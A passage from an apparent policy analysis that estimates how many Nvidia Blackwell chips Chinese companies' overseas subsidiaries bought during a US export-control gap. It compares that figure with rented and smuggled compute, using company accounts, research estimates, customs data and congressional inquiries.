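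### Where the sales would appear in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia also breaks down its revenue by country in its accounts, but these figures are little help in working out who ends up with the chips. Until mid-2025, Nvidia assigned each sale to the place where it sent the bill. In its report for August to October 2025, it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters. It explained that the billing location was often just the office that handled a customer's invoices, and that the products almost always went elsewhere.

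Nvidia changed its method in the middle of the non-enforcement period, but it recalculated its earlier figures, so the new series is consistent. The new method resembles the headquarters test in the export rules, except that Nvidia applies it only to its direct customer, which is usually a server maker.

If Lanting Malaysia buys ten racks from a server maker in Taiwan, Nvidia records the chips as Taiwanese revenue, or presumably as American revenue if the seller is Aivres. Only a purchase directly from Nvidia could appear under China, and Nvidia says the Commerce Department's letter required a licence for such a purchase.

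The figures for China are still worth checking because a direct purchase is the only kind that might show up in the accounts. The table gives Nvidia's revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong. The November to January figure comes from subtracting the first nine months from the full year in Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026).

| Nvidia quarter | Revenue from China-headquartered customers |
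|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $9.7 billion |
| May–July 2025 | $4.0 billion |
| August–October 2025 | $3.0 billion |
| November 2025–January 2026 | $3.1 billion |
| February–April 2026 | $4.6 billion |
| May–July 2026 | $7.9 billion |

These totals include every Nvidia product, including gaming graphics cards and chips for cars. The first quarter included $4.6 billion of Hopper data-centre products. Excluding Hopper, China-headquartered customers were buying about $5.1 billion of products per quarter before the non-enforcement period began.

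In each of the next four quarters, they bought between $3.0 billion and $4.6 billion of Nvidia products. Little of this was spent on the H20, since Nvidia called its H20 sales in August to October "insignificant" and shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China in February to April 2026. The four quarters add up to $14.6 billion, which would buy 365,000 Blackwell chips at $40,000 each. The real number of direct purchases must be far lower, because the revenue also covers graphics cards and other products, so there is no sign of a wave of direct Blackwell purchases.

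The last quarter in the table is harder to explain. Nvidia (2026) reported $7.9 billion in revenue from China-headquartered customers in May to July 2026, 73% more than in the quarter before. Its whole graphics segment, which includes cards for games and workstations, had about the same revenue worldwide. Taiwanese firms buy many of those cards, so the Chinese customers must also have bought some data-centre products.

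Some of these may have been subsidiary purchases, but eight of the quarter's 13 weeks came after the May 2026 guidance, when sellers could no longer claim confusion about the licence. If subsidiaries had been buying Blackwells directly from Nvidia, revenue should have fallen in those weeks. The increase could also have come from a Chinese or Hong Kong server maker buying chips for customers in other countries, because Nvidia would count those sales under China wherever the servers went.

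### What sales through server makers hide

Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to 25 January 2026 came from orders for end customers in the United States and Europe. Its revenue from Taiwanese customers that year was $42.3 billion, so at most about $10.2 billion was for end customers elsewhere.

The $10.2 billion in sales that Taiwanese server makers made outside the United States and Europe equals about 250,000 chips at $40,000 each, or about 340,000 at $30,000. They therefore can't have sold 500,000 Blackwells to Chinese subsidiaries by January 2026. Even 200,000 would have been most of those sales, some of which were of older chips.

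The American and European share was even higher in August to October 2025, at 86%, leaving at most $1.9 billion, or about 48,000 to 64,000 chips, for the rest of the world. If Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries bought a large number of chips, they must have bought most of them in other quarters or from other server makers.

This test relies on Nvidia knowing who the end customers are. In a passage of its annual report that Epoch AI quotes, Nvidia says it estimates these figures from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. Nvidia's figures would still place a Chinese-owned buyer outside the United States and Europe if it presented itself as a Singaporean company, but they would miss a buyer that posed as an American one.

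Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China, including those in Singapore and Malaysia, together spent only $4.3 billion directly with Nvidia in the year to January 2026. At $30,000 each, that would buy at most 143,000 chips, and the total also includes spending on Nvidia's other products. A Singaporean company with hidden Chinese owners could therefore have bought tens of thousands of Blackwells directly, but not hundreds of thousands.

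The large unknown is where the chips sold to American customers ended up. Nvidia recorded $149.6 billion from these customers in the same year and published no estimate of where their end customers were. Most of this came from hyperscalers buying for themselves, but it also includes sales to Dell, Super Micro and presumably Aivres, all of which sell servers abroad. The $8 billion that Nvidia would earn on 200,000 chips is about 5% of the American total, too little to notice in the accounts.

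The chips that Aivres shipped to Southeast Asia probably appear as US sales in Nvidia's accounts. If most of the purchases went through American server makers, the accounts are consistent with a total of either 20,000 or 500,000 chips.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* cites American newspapers, which reported in November 2026 that the inquiry was at an early stage. The *Wall Street Journal* could not establish exactly what it was about. There is no particular reason to think it concerns revenue by country, but until the inquiry ends, any calculation based on Nvidia's accounts is a little more likely to be wrong.

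### Would Epoch AI have noticed?

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Epoch AI's method would give nearly the same share if these companies' subsidiaries had bought 200,000 Blackwells, so the low share is little evidence that they bought few.

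Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia and other companies have sold, mainly from revenue and average prices. It then divides them among the large owners. For the hyperscalers it relies on capital spending, analysts' estimates and Nvidia's statements about its customers. For xAI it uses the capacity of the company's data centres, and for CoreWeave the power that the company says it has in operation.

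Epoch AI assigns chips to China by model, and none of the models it assigns is a Blackwell. It assumes that Chinese customers bought the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20 and the H800, along with AMD's equivalent and all of Huawei's AI chips. It also assigns them a share of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first export controls in 2022.

Epoch AI puts the remaining chips in a category called "Other", which covers smaller neoclouds, government-backed projects, research laboratories and companies that buy chips for their own use. If Lanting Malaysia bought 720 Blackwells from a server maker, they would be counted there. So would Megaspeed's chips, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company rather than its customer. Epoch AI doesn't try to establish which country the chips are in.

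"Sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that governments support, is a likely place within "Other" for purchases with Chinese connections. Nvidia earned about 15% of its data-centre revenue from these projects in 2025 and named Singapore as one of the main countries involved, alongside Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Companies, not governments, own most of the projects, and Epoch AI has no full list of the owners.

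Epoch AI's data put an upper limit on the subsidiaries' purchases, though they don't show the purchases themselves. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The five largest American hyperscalers owned over 70% of that total, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Everyone else owned a little under 5 million, or about 3.6 million excluding CoreWeave and xAI.

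A million Blackwells have about as much computing power as 2.5 million H100s. If Chinese subsidiaries had received a million Blackwells by the end of 2025, they would have owned about 70% of the computing power left for all the world's smaller neoclouds, sovereign projects, companies and laboratories, which can't be right. Their share would have been about 35% with 500,000 chips, which is very unlikely, and about 14% with 200,000. Chips that smugglers moved into China through small Asian cloud firms also come out of that remaining computing power, so the real limit on how many the subsidiaries could have bought is lower.

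These figures would not include deliveries in the first five months of 2026. A total that looks too high for the end of 2025 could be more plausible if many of the chips arrived later, when Nvidia was selling more. But the subsidiaries would then have had to buy chips even faster and find data-centre space at the same pace.

If subsidiaries received 200,000 Blackwells by the end of 2025, correcting Epoch AI's data would move 500,000 H100-equivalents from "Other" to China and raise China's share from about 5% to about 7.5%. The addition would exceed all the Nvidia computing power that China has bought through official channels since 2022, which Epoch AI estimates at about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

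## How does it compare with rented and smuggled chips?

If Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries bought 200,000 Blackwell chips, they gained about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By the central estimates, that is about half of what Chinese companies rent abroad and three-quarters of what smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Those estimates have very wide ranges. Purchases could have been the largest of the three routes if the subsidiaries bought 500,000 chips, or by far the smallest if the Reuters source was mistaken.

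### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Only the cloud companies know how much computing power their Chinese customers rent, and they don't publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. There are also no licence applications to count, because these rentals were legal, even in data centres inside the United States (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*).

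King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that China was renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The analysis appeared on 22 May 2026, nine days before BIS issued its guidance.

King reached the upper figure by subtraction. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. American AI laboratories such as OpenAI use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million. King then sorted through the smaller owners, some of which don't rent out their chips, and arrived at about 9 million. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported.

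The range is so wide because the lower figure covers only the deals that reporters found, while the upper figure is everything on the market, which Chinese companies could only be renting if nobody else were renting anything. King thinks the truth is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate, but some of the largest reported deals were still plans. For example, ByteDance's 500 racks in Malaysia would provide 90,000 H100-equivalents, but no report confirms that they arrived. On the other hand, reporters have surely missed some rentals.

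ChinaTalk's estimate from spring 2026 is more useful as a central figure. ChinaTalk gave each known or suspected project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The median was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The multiplier is a guess, and ChinaTalk calls this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties".

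### The ByteDance and Oracle cluster

The project that affects ChinaTalk's estimate most is a group of data centres in Johor, where ByteDance is thought to rent chips from the American cloud company Oracle. The best-known figures for it come from *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, by Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expected the companies' largest shared cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts by mid-2026 and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028, and believed ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips.

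Each B300 needs 2.3 to 2.8 kilowatts, depending on whether the figure includes cooling, so 600 to 700 megawatts could run between 210,000 and 300,000 of them. A middle value of 250,000 would equal about 625,000 H100-equivalents if a B300 counts the same as a B200. This one cluster would then come close to King's lower figure for all Chinese rentals.

These numbers are a power forecast made a year ahead, and some of the power may run older Hopper chips. The cluster could therefore have far fewer than 250,000 Blackwells.

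Oracle owns the hardware, so the cluster is a rental. If the Reuters source mistakenly counted this site as ByteDance's, that alone could account for a couple of hundred thousand chips. But someone with deep knowledge of the supply chain should know that Oracle was the buyer.

SemiAnalysis's report also gives some reason to think ByteDance has room for chips of its own. Ontiveros and colleagues name ByteDance as by far the largest customer of DayOne, a data-centre landlord, with Oracle second. They expected DayOne to have more than a gigawatt under contract by mid-2026, mostly for these two customers, with about half of the total in operation. ByteDance's share of the operating half would be well over 100 megawatts, enough for more than 40,000 Blackwells. But ByteDance may use that space for TikTok's ordinary servers, older AI chips or racks that a cloud company owns.

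### How much have smugglers moved?

Smuggling leaves more evidence than renting because prosecutors publish indictments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. At the export end, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or left for China in 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some of the allegations may be false, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each sold and added an allowance for companies that smuggle without a dealer, which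 gave a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is an average of the two methods' simulated results, with more weight on the first.

The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators have found a quarter of the smuggled chips, but its range runs from 10% to 80%. For every 100 chips found, that range implies between 25 and 900 undetected ones. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like smuggling servers through Malaysia.

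The Super Micro case, with about 80,000 chips, and the Megaspeed case, with 50,000, make up almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company had imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

Two other estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

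The smuggling figures for 2025 alone are a fairer comparison with subsidiary purchases, because the non-enforcement period began in May of that year. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, and about half of the chips were Blackwells. If subsidiaries bought 200,000 Blackwells, they obtained more in about a year than smugglers did in 2025.

### What customs records and documents show

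Trade statistics provide a partial check on the smuggling estimates. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Juniewicz's September 2026 Epoch AI study, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

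Smuggling would explain the difference of $3.2 billion. A smuggler has to hide the goods from Malaysian customs, for example by declaring them as something else, but has less reason to lie in China, where selling the chips is legal. Differences like this can also arise innocently if the two countries classify the same machine differently, or if Malaysia records a shipment to China through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong.

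If all of the $3.2 billion went to Blackwell systems at $45,000 to $69,000 a chip, it bought 46,000 to 71,000 chips. If it all went to H100 servers at the price in Megaspeed's records, it bought about 104,000 chips. Both cases fall between 100,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a sixth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, which is a plausible share for one route among several.

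The study helps little in counting subsidiary purchases, because a rack that Lanting Malaysia, the fictional subsidiary, bought and kept in Johor would not appear in trade between Malaysia and China. Imports into Malaysia are more relevant. Tom's Hardware suggested that purchases by subsidiaries could explain a 366% increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but purchases by Oracle, Aolani and other cloud companies building in Johor could also explain it.

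C4ADS, by contrast, counted only chips it could find in documents. In Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

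Together these come to about $15 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, since it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly. Searching documents can miss nearly all of a trade that other evidence suggests is worth billions, so the lack of a documented purchase by a named subsidiary doesn't rule out many such purchases.

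### The three routes side by side

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, 100,000 Blackwells equal 250,000 H100-equivalents, 200,000 Blackwells equal 500,000, and 500,000 Blackwells equal 1.25 million. The table compares each of these totals with the other estimates.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | 100,000 Blackwells | 200,000 Blackwells | 500,000 Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental, reported deals only | 670,000 | 37% | 75% | 187% |
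| Rental, median of simulation | 1,026,000 | 24% | 49% | 122% |
| Rental, everything on the market | 9 million | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| Smuggling, 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 38% | 76% | 189% |
| Smuggling, 2025 only | 480,000 | 52% | 104% | 260% |
| All computing power available to China | 2.8 million | 9% | 18% | 45% |

The last row is ChinaTalk's estimate of all the chips Chinese companies can use, which ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Besides rented and smuggled chips, it includes about 904,000 H100-equivalents of chips that Chinese companies designed and about 460,000 of chips that foreign companies sold to China legally.

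ChinaTalk's total includes about 1.8 million inside China, or 9% of the world's 20 million. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar estimate, putting China's share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at about 10%, based on customs records and Chinese production. The agreement supports ChinaTalk's figures for chips in China but not its figure for rentals, the one that subsidiary purchases could distort.

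### Which estimates may already include the purchases

Adding 500,000 H100-equivalents to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million could count some chips twice. ChinaTalk's rental figure includes "dedicated clusters built by Chinese entities abroad" and Tencent's and Alibaba's projects across Southeast Asia, and it does not separate chips these companies own from chips they rent. If Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary had bought racks for one of these projects, ChinaTalk might already have counted them as remote access.

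King's upper figure probably also includes subsidiary purchases. It relies on Epoch AI's ownership data, which count a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia among the world's small, unidentified owners. King's lower figure should not include them, unless a journalist mistook a purchase for a rental.

Epoch AI's smuggling model leaves out chips that stay outside China, so it overlaps with subsidiary purchases only where a subsidiary sent the chips it bought to China. Megaspeed is the obvious candidate. If its ultimate parent is Chinese and the 50,000 missing chips are in China, the ones it bought during the non-enforcement period belong in both totals.

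ChinaTalk's second estimate starts from what Chinese companies do with their chips, so in principle it covers every route by which they get them. ChinaTalk added up the computing power needed for chatbots, business customers, recommendation feeds, surveillance and training new models, and concluded that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that only 20% of chips are working at any moment, it arrived at 2.8 million, the same as the first estimate.

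That match is weak evidence because the estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of chips that are working. It would be 5.6 million H100-equivalents if the share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%. Changing the assumption from 20% to 17% adds about 490,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the same as 200,000 Blackwells. A small error in the assumption could therefore hide a purchase on the scale that Reuters reported.

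### What owners have that tenants don't

A company can do the same calculations on rented Blackwells as on ones it owns. Renting and owning differ in who controls the chips, how long the company can use them and what happens to them afterwards.

An owner decides who has access to the machines. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but Tan notes that they are technically able to, and that US law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from American providers. That would concern ByteDance at an Oracle site more than Tencent at a Japanese one. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States.

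Owners also have a more secure supply than renters. Tan says Washington could quickly use cloud controls if Chinese AI became more threatening, and it has since begun to do so with the November 2026 licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. When a rental contract ends, the renter has to find another cloud company with spare chips, while an owner can keep running its chips until they wear out.

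How much this is worth depends on the contract's length. Tan writes that many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, which is most of a chip's useful life. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that contracts with small cloud companies usually ran for two to three years. Datasection's first contract, for chips that Tencent reportedly uses, was for three years.

Even a company that owns its chips needs spare parts, repairs and software updates from Nvidia and the server maker. ChinaTalk questions how usable large clusters of smuggled chips are, because Nvidia would not service them. A subsidiary that bought chips without a licence could have the same problem, although BIS said that its guidance does not require data-centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they have.

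Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists cost, complexity and regulation as obstacles for Chinese companies that hope to rent Rubin, Blackwell's successor. But buying requires billions of dollars upfront and a team to run the machines, so it may not be cheaper than renting.

Owners can resell their chips, unlike companies that rent them remotely, and this difference should worry Washington most. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. The GB300 racks that Speedmatrix ordered cost about $3.2 million each, so one might sell there for $4.8 million to $6.4 million. Moving it to China would be illegal, but the markup gives its owner a reason to do it.

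Restricted chips may also be going to Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, from November 2026, describes Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says its chips came from Malaysia. These are advertisements, so they don't show that any chips reached Russia.

### Which Chinese models came from chips abroad?

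Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao are the best-documented cases. The *Financial Times* reported that parts of their training took place overseas. Tan goes further, writing that the two companies seem to have relied mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. INF Tech used its Indonesian Blackwells to train systems for finance and science.

The evidence on Kimi K3 is weaker. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model in July 2026, and it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The accusation covers smuggling and renting, but not a purchase by a subsidiary.

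In other cases, the model is unknown. The Chinese engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia in March 2025 planned to take their finished models home, according to Fortune (2025), and Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the matter. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Researchers may be able to tell from such traces what kind of chip a company used, but not who owned it.

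No published account links a Chinese model to Blackwells that a subsidiary owned, but training can take few enough chips that such a model could exist without anyone noticing. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, said that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic power as H100s. Ten NVL72 racks, such as the ones Lanting Malaysia bought, could in theory do that much work in about 65 days.

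This calculation leaves out experiments and failed attempts, and V3 dates from the end of 2024, so a leading model in 2026 would need much more computing power. But INF Tech could have repeated V3's published training run on its 2,300 chips in about three weeks, so Tan's remark that they were "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new frontier model seems too strong.

### Did the gap cancel the controls?

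Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, has argued that the gap amounted to cancelling US controls on AI chips. This is close to right as a description of the law if sellers needed no licence, because Chinese companies could then have bought any number of Blackwells for use in most of the world.

Chinese companies' overseas purchases don't appear to have had the same effect as cancelling the export controls. Chinese AI companies were still short of computing power in the spring of 2026, when Understanding AI cited an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much as the whole Chinese AI industry. Buyers in China were also still paying smugglers well above the normal price in 2025. Companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips would have had less reason to pay so much, though these prices are weaker evidence than they seem because a chip in Shanghai has advantages over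 one in Johor, especially for work with data that Chinese law keeps in the country.

Even the larger totals would have raised Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power only moderately. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies have the use of about 14% of it. If that figure includes none of the subsidiaries' Blackwells, adding 200,000 would raise it to about 16.5%, and adding 500,000 to about 20%.

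There is a good deal of truth in the opposite argument, that the gap hardly mattered because Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips. Nvidia could sell every Blackwell it made, so a rack that a Chinese subsidiary didn't buy would have gone to someone else, quite possibly a cloud company in Johor with a Chinese customer. The purchases therefore increased China's computing power by less than the combined power of the chips bought.

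Rental also made some other limits look odd. King notes that the US reportedly capped H200 licences at 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, but there was no cap on renting. The 36,000 Blackwells in ByteDance's Malaysian plan would have more computing power than 75,000 H200s.

But the argument depends on renting staying legal and available, which the November 2026 rule has already made less certain. It also leaves out the possibility that chips bought in Malaysia are resold into China. If subsidiaries did buy 200,000 Blackwells, the main consequence was probably that the US government lost control over hardware it could otherwise have restricted later. Chinese companies could have rented much of the same computing power, at least until the rules changed.

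## Have official inquiries produced a count?

No US agency or committee has published a count of the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries bought, and hardly any of the public inquiries asked for one. Members of Congress asked how the gap had opened, why Chinese companies could keep the chips they had obtained through it, and whether a similar gap remained at TSMC. BIS then turned to rented chips. Its November 2026 rule could produce the first official records of large Blackwell installations that serve Chinese companies, but existing data centres have until February 2027 to get the licences it requires.

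### The first questions, in June 2026

By 5 June, Trump administration officials were looking into whether companies had used the alleged gap, Hawkins reported for Bloomberg. The officials could consult licence applications, but these would not show unlicensed sales. They could also consult the declarations that exporters file for large shipments leaving the United States, which list the goods and the recipient but not the recipient's ultimate parent. These declarations would cover servers sent from California to Johor, but not servers shipped there directly from a factory in Taiwan.

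In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, two senior Democrats on the committee, wrote that the administration "may have inadvertently allowed" advanced chips to flow to companies headquartered in China. They called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, but neither gave a number nor asked for one. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: Trump Administration Right to Close Loophole in America's Export Controls* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, praised the administration for closing the loophole. He did not say how many chips had gone through it either.

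David Feith, who formerly worked on technology at the National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that Chinese companies had "apparently" been getting advanced chips through the loophole for months (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). His written testimony gives no quantity and cites no evidence of his own for these purchases. It repeats Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, which does not count purchases by subsidiaries.

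Feith also offered indirect evidence. China had received no H200s by April 2026, and he thought one reason might be that some Chinese buyers were already getting better chips through smuggling, remote access and overseas purchases. This is plausible, but he also suggested that Beijing wanted its companies to use Huawei's chips, which would explain the delay even if subsidiaries had bought no chips.

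### Kessler before the House

Kessler, who runs BIS, defended his budget request before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Huizenga pressed him about the Blackwells that Chinese companies could keep, and that Kessler told companies without a licence to disclose the violation themselves. In the published accounts, Huizenga did not ask how many chips there were, and Kessler did not give a figure.

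Kessler's answer suggests that BIS could have a partial count from companies' disclosures of violations, which it expects to describe the goods and give their quantity and value. BIS doesn't publish these disclosures, and a case can take years to reach a public settlement. BIS could therefore know about tens of thousands of chips that the public doesn't know about, or it could have received no disclosures.

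Kessler gave a quantity only for the H200, a different chip. He told the committee that very few had been shipped under licence, although BIS had approved about $10 billion worth, according to Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service. BIS could provide this information because the H200 sales went through its licensing system, but it has no comparable record of sales for which nobody sought a licence.

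The agency may also have lacked the staff to reconstruct a count. Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and asked for $215 million more, which would bring the agency's budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 additional enforcement officers. Tracing a year of server makers' sales, most of which were delivered outside the United States, would be a large job for an overburdened unit, since many companies made them.

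### The letters from Warren and Moolenaar

Three days after the hearing, Warren invoked a statute to demand information from the Commerce Department. She is the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, its most senior minority-party member. Ranking members usually cannot force an agency to hand over documents, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the department to give them, on request, information it has obtained under the export regulations. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced her demand on 23 July.

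The letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), is dated 17 July and contains six requests. Only the first concerns sales to Chinese-owned companies. In it, Warren asked for any letter, advisory opinion or other written communication since 13 May 2025 that told a company whether it needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to such a buyer.

That request would test the anonymous memo's allegation that BIS had confirmed in writing that a company needed no licence. BIS denied the allegation. Any such message could show Warren which companies had asked about the gap, and perhaps which ones planned to use it, but not how many chips they shipped.

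Her other five requests concern chips from foundries such as TSMC. In one of them, she asks for numbers, including how many licence applications BIS received, granted and denied. Even if those figures become public, they would not count subsidiary purchases, because they would cover chips that foundries make for outside designers, not sales of Nvidia's servers.

Warren set a deadline of 7 August, and no count has come to light as a result. Even a complete answer might not have contained one, because the law covers only information that Commerce has obtained, and sellers may never have told the department about these sales. The law also restricts what a committee can publish from information it receives in confidence, so Warren could have learned something useful that she can't release.

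Moolenaar treated the subsidiary gap as settled in a letter to Kessler, quoted on 10 August in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026). He thanked BIS for the May guidance and asked it to confirm that foundries still had to investigate their customers. He added that many in the semiconductor industry "already appear to have adopted this interpretation", but he was writing about the licence requirement for foundries, so the remark is not evidence of how server makers such as Dell or Aivres had read the rules on subsidiaries.

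By August, a leading critic in each party had moved on to TSMC without publicly asking how many Blackwells the subsidiaries had bought. They may have thought nobody could find out, or that a gap they believed was still open mattered more than one BIS had closed.

### Chips already installed

In the May guidance, BIS let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using and servicing the advanced chips they already had. Huizenga's objection is understandable, because a Chinese company that had bought Blackwells through the gap could run them for years, while one whose suppliers had obeyed the headquarters test would have none. Letting buyers keep the chips also gives them a reason to buy quickly if another gap opens.

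There are good arguments on the other side. The company that operates a data centre often didn't buy the chips in it, and may not know who owns the firm that did. BIS had caused much of the confusion, and would have struggled to enforce an order to switch off machines in Johor. Owners of idle racks would also want to sell them, quite possibly to smugglers, while racks that stay in use are at least easier to find. The original sellers can still face penalties.

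On balance the choice was defensible, but BIS wasted an opportunity. It could have required operators to report their chips and name the owners in return for the permission, and it does not appear to have done so. Some operators would have kept quiet or lied, but BIS would probably still have had a usable minimum figure by the end of the summer.

### The August review and the Megaspeed investigation

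In August, BIS's enforcement arm was reviewing how Chinese AI companies use Nvidia chips outside China. According to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report, officials were drawing up one list of countries where black markets move restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The review began a few days after a White House official accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of using restricted chips.

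Neither list was designed to find purchases by subsidiaries. The second might have turned up some by accident, because engineers in Hangzhou would log in the same way whether Lanting Malaysia owned the racks or rented them. But a list of countries doesn't include chip counts, and officials would still have had to find out who owned the hardware at each site.

The review also faced a legal difficulty because BIS's powers were designed to control the movement of goods. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that export controls did not cover providing cloud computing. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It therefore had little reason to collect figures on rentals, and without them it is hard to tell which Blackwells in Southeast Asia Chinese companies owned and which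 they rented.

Investigators have gone much further with Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud firm that BIS later blacklisted. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the case based on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The next month, its agents carried out on-site checks with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

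The US government has thus had a chance to compare sales records with the machines on site for at least one large buyer. It has not published any resulting count, and prosecutors have reason not to release evidence before a trial. To count purchases by all Chinese subsidiaries, BIS would need similar records from every large server maker. Most of those records should still exist, because US rules require companies to keep export records for five years.

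### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, when the government's official journal published it. The rule created two relevant licence requirements. One covers chips for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The other covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American ultimate parent.

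BIS gives no figure for past purchases in the rule's summary or its opening account of the changes, though it restates there that sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever the buyer is. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS had not quantified the remote computing at issue either. In the Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" but did not say how much computing power it had gained.

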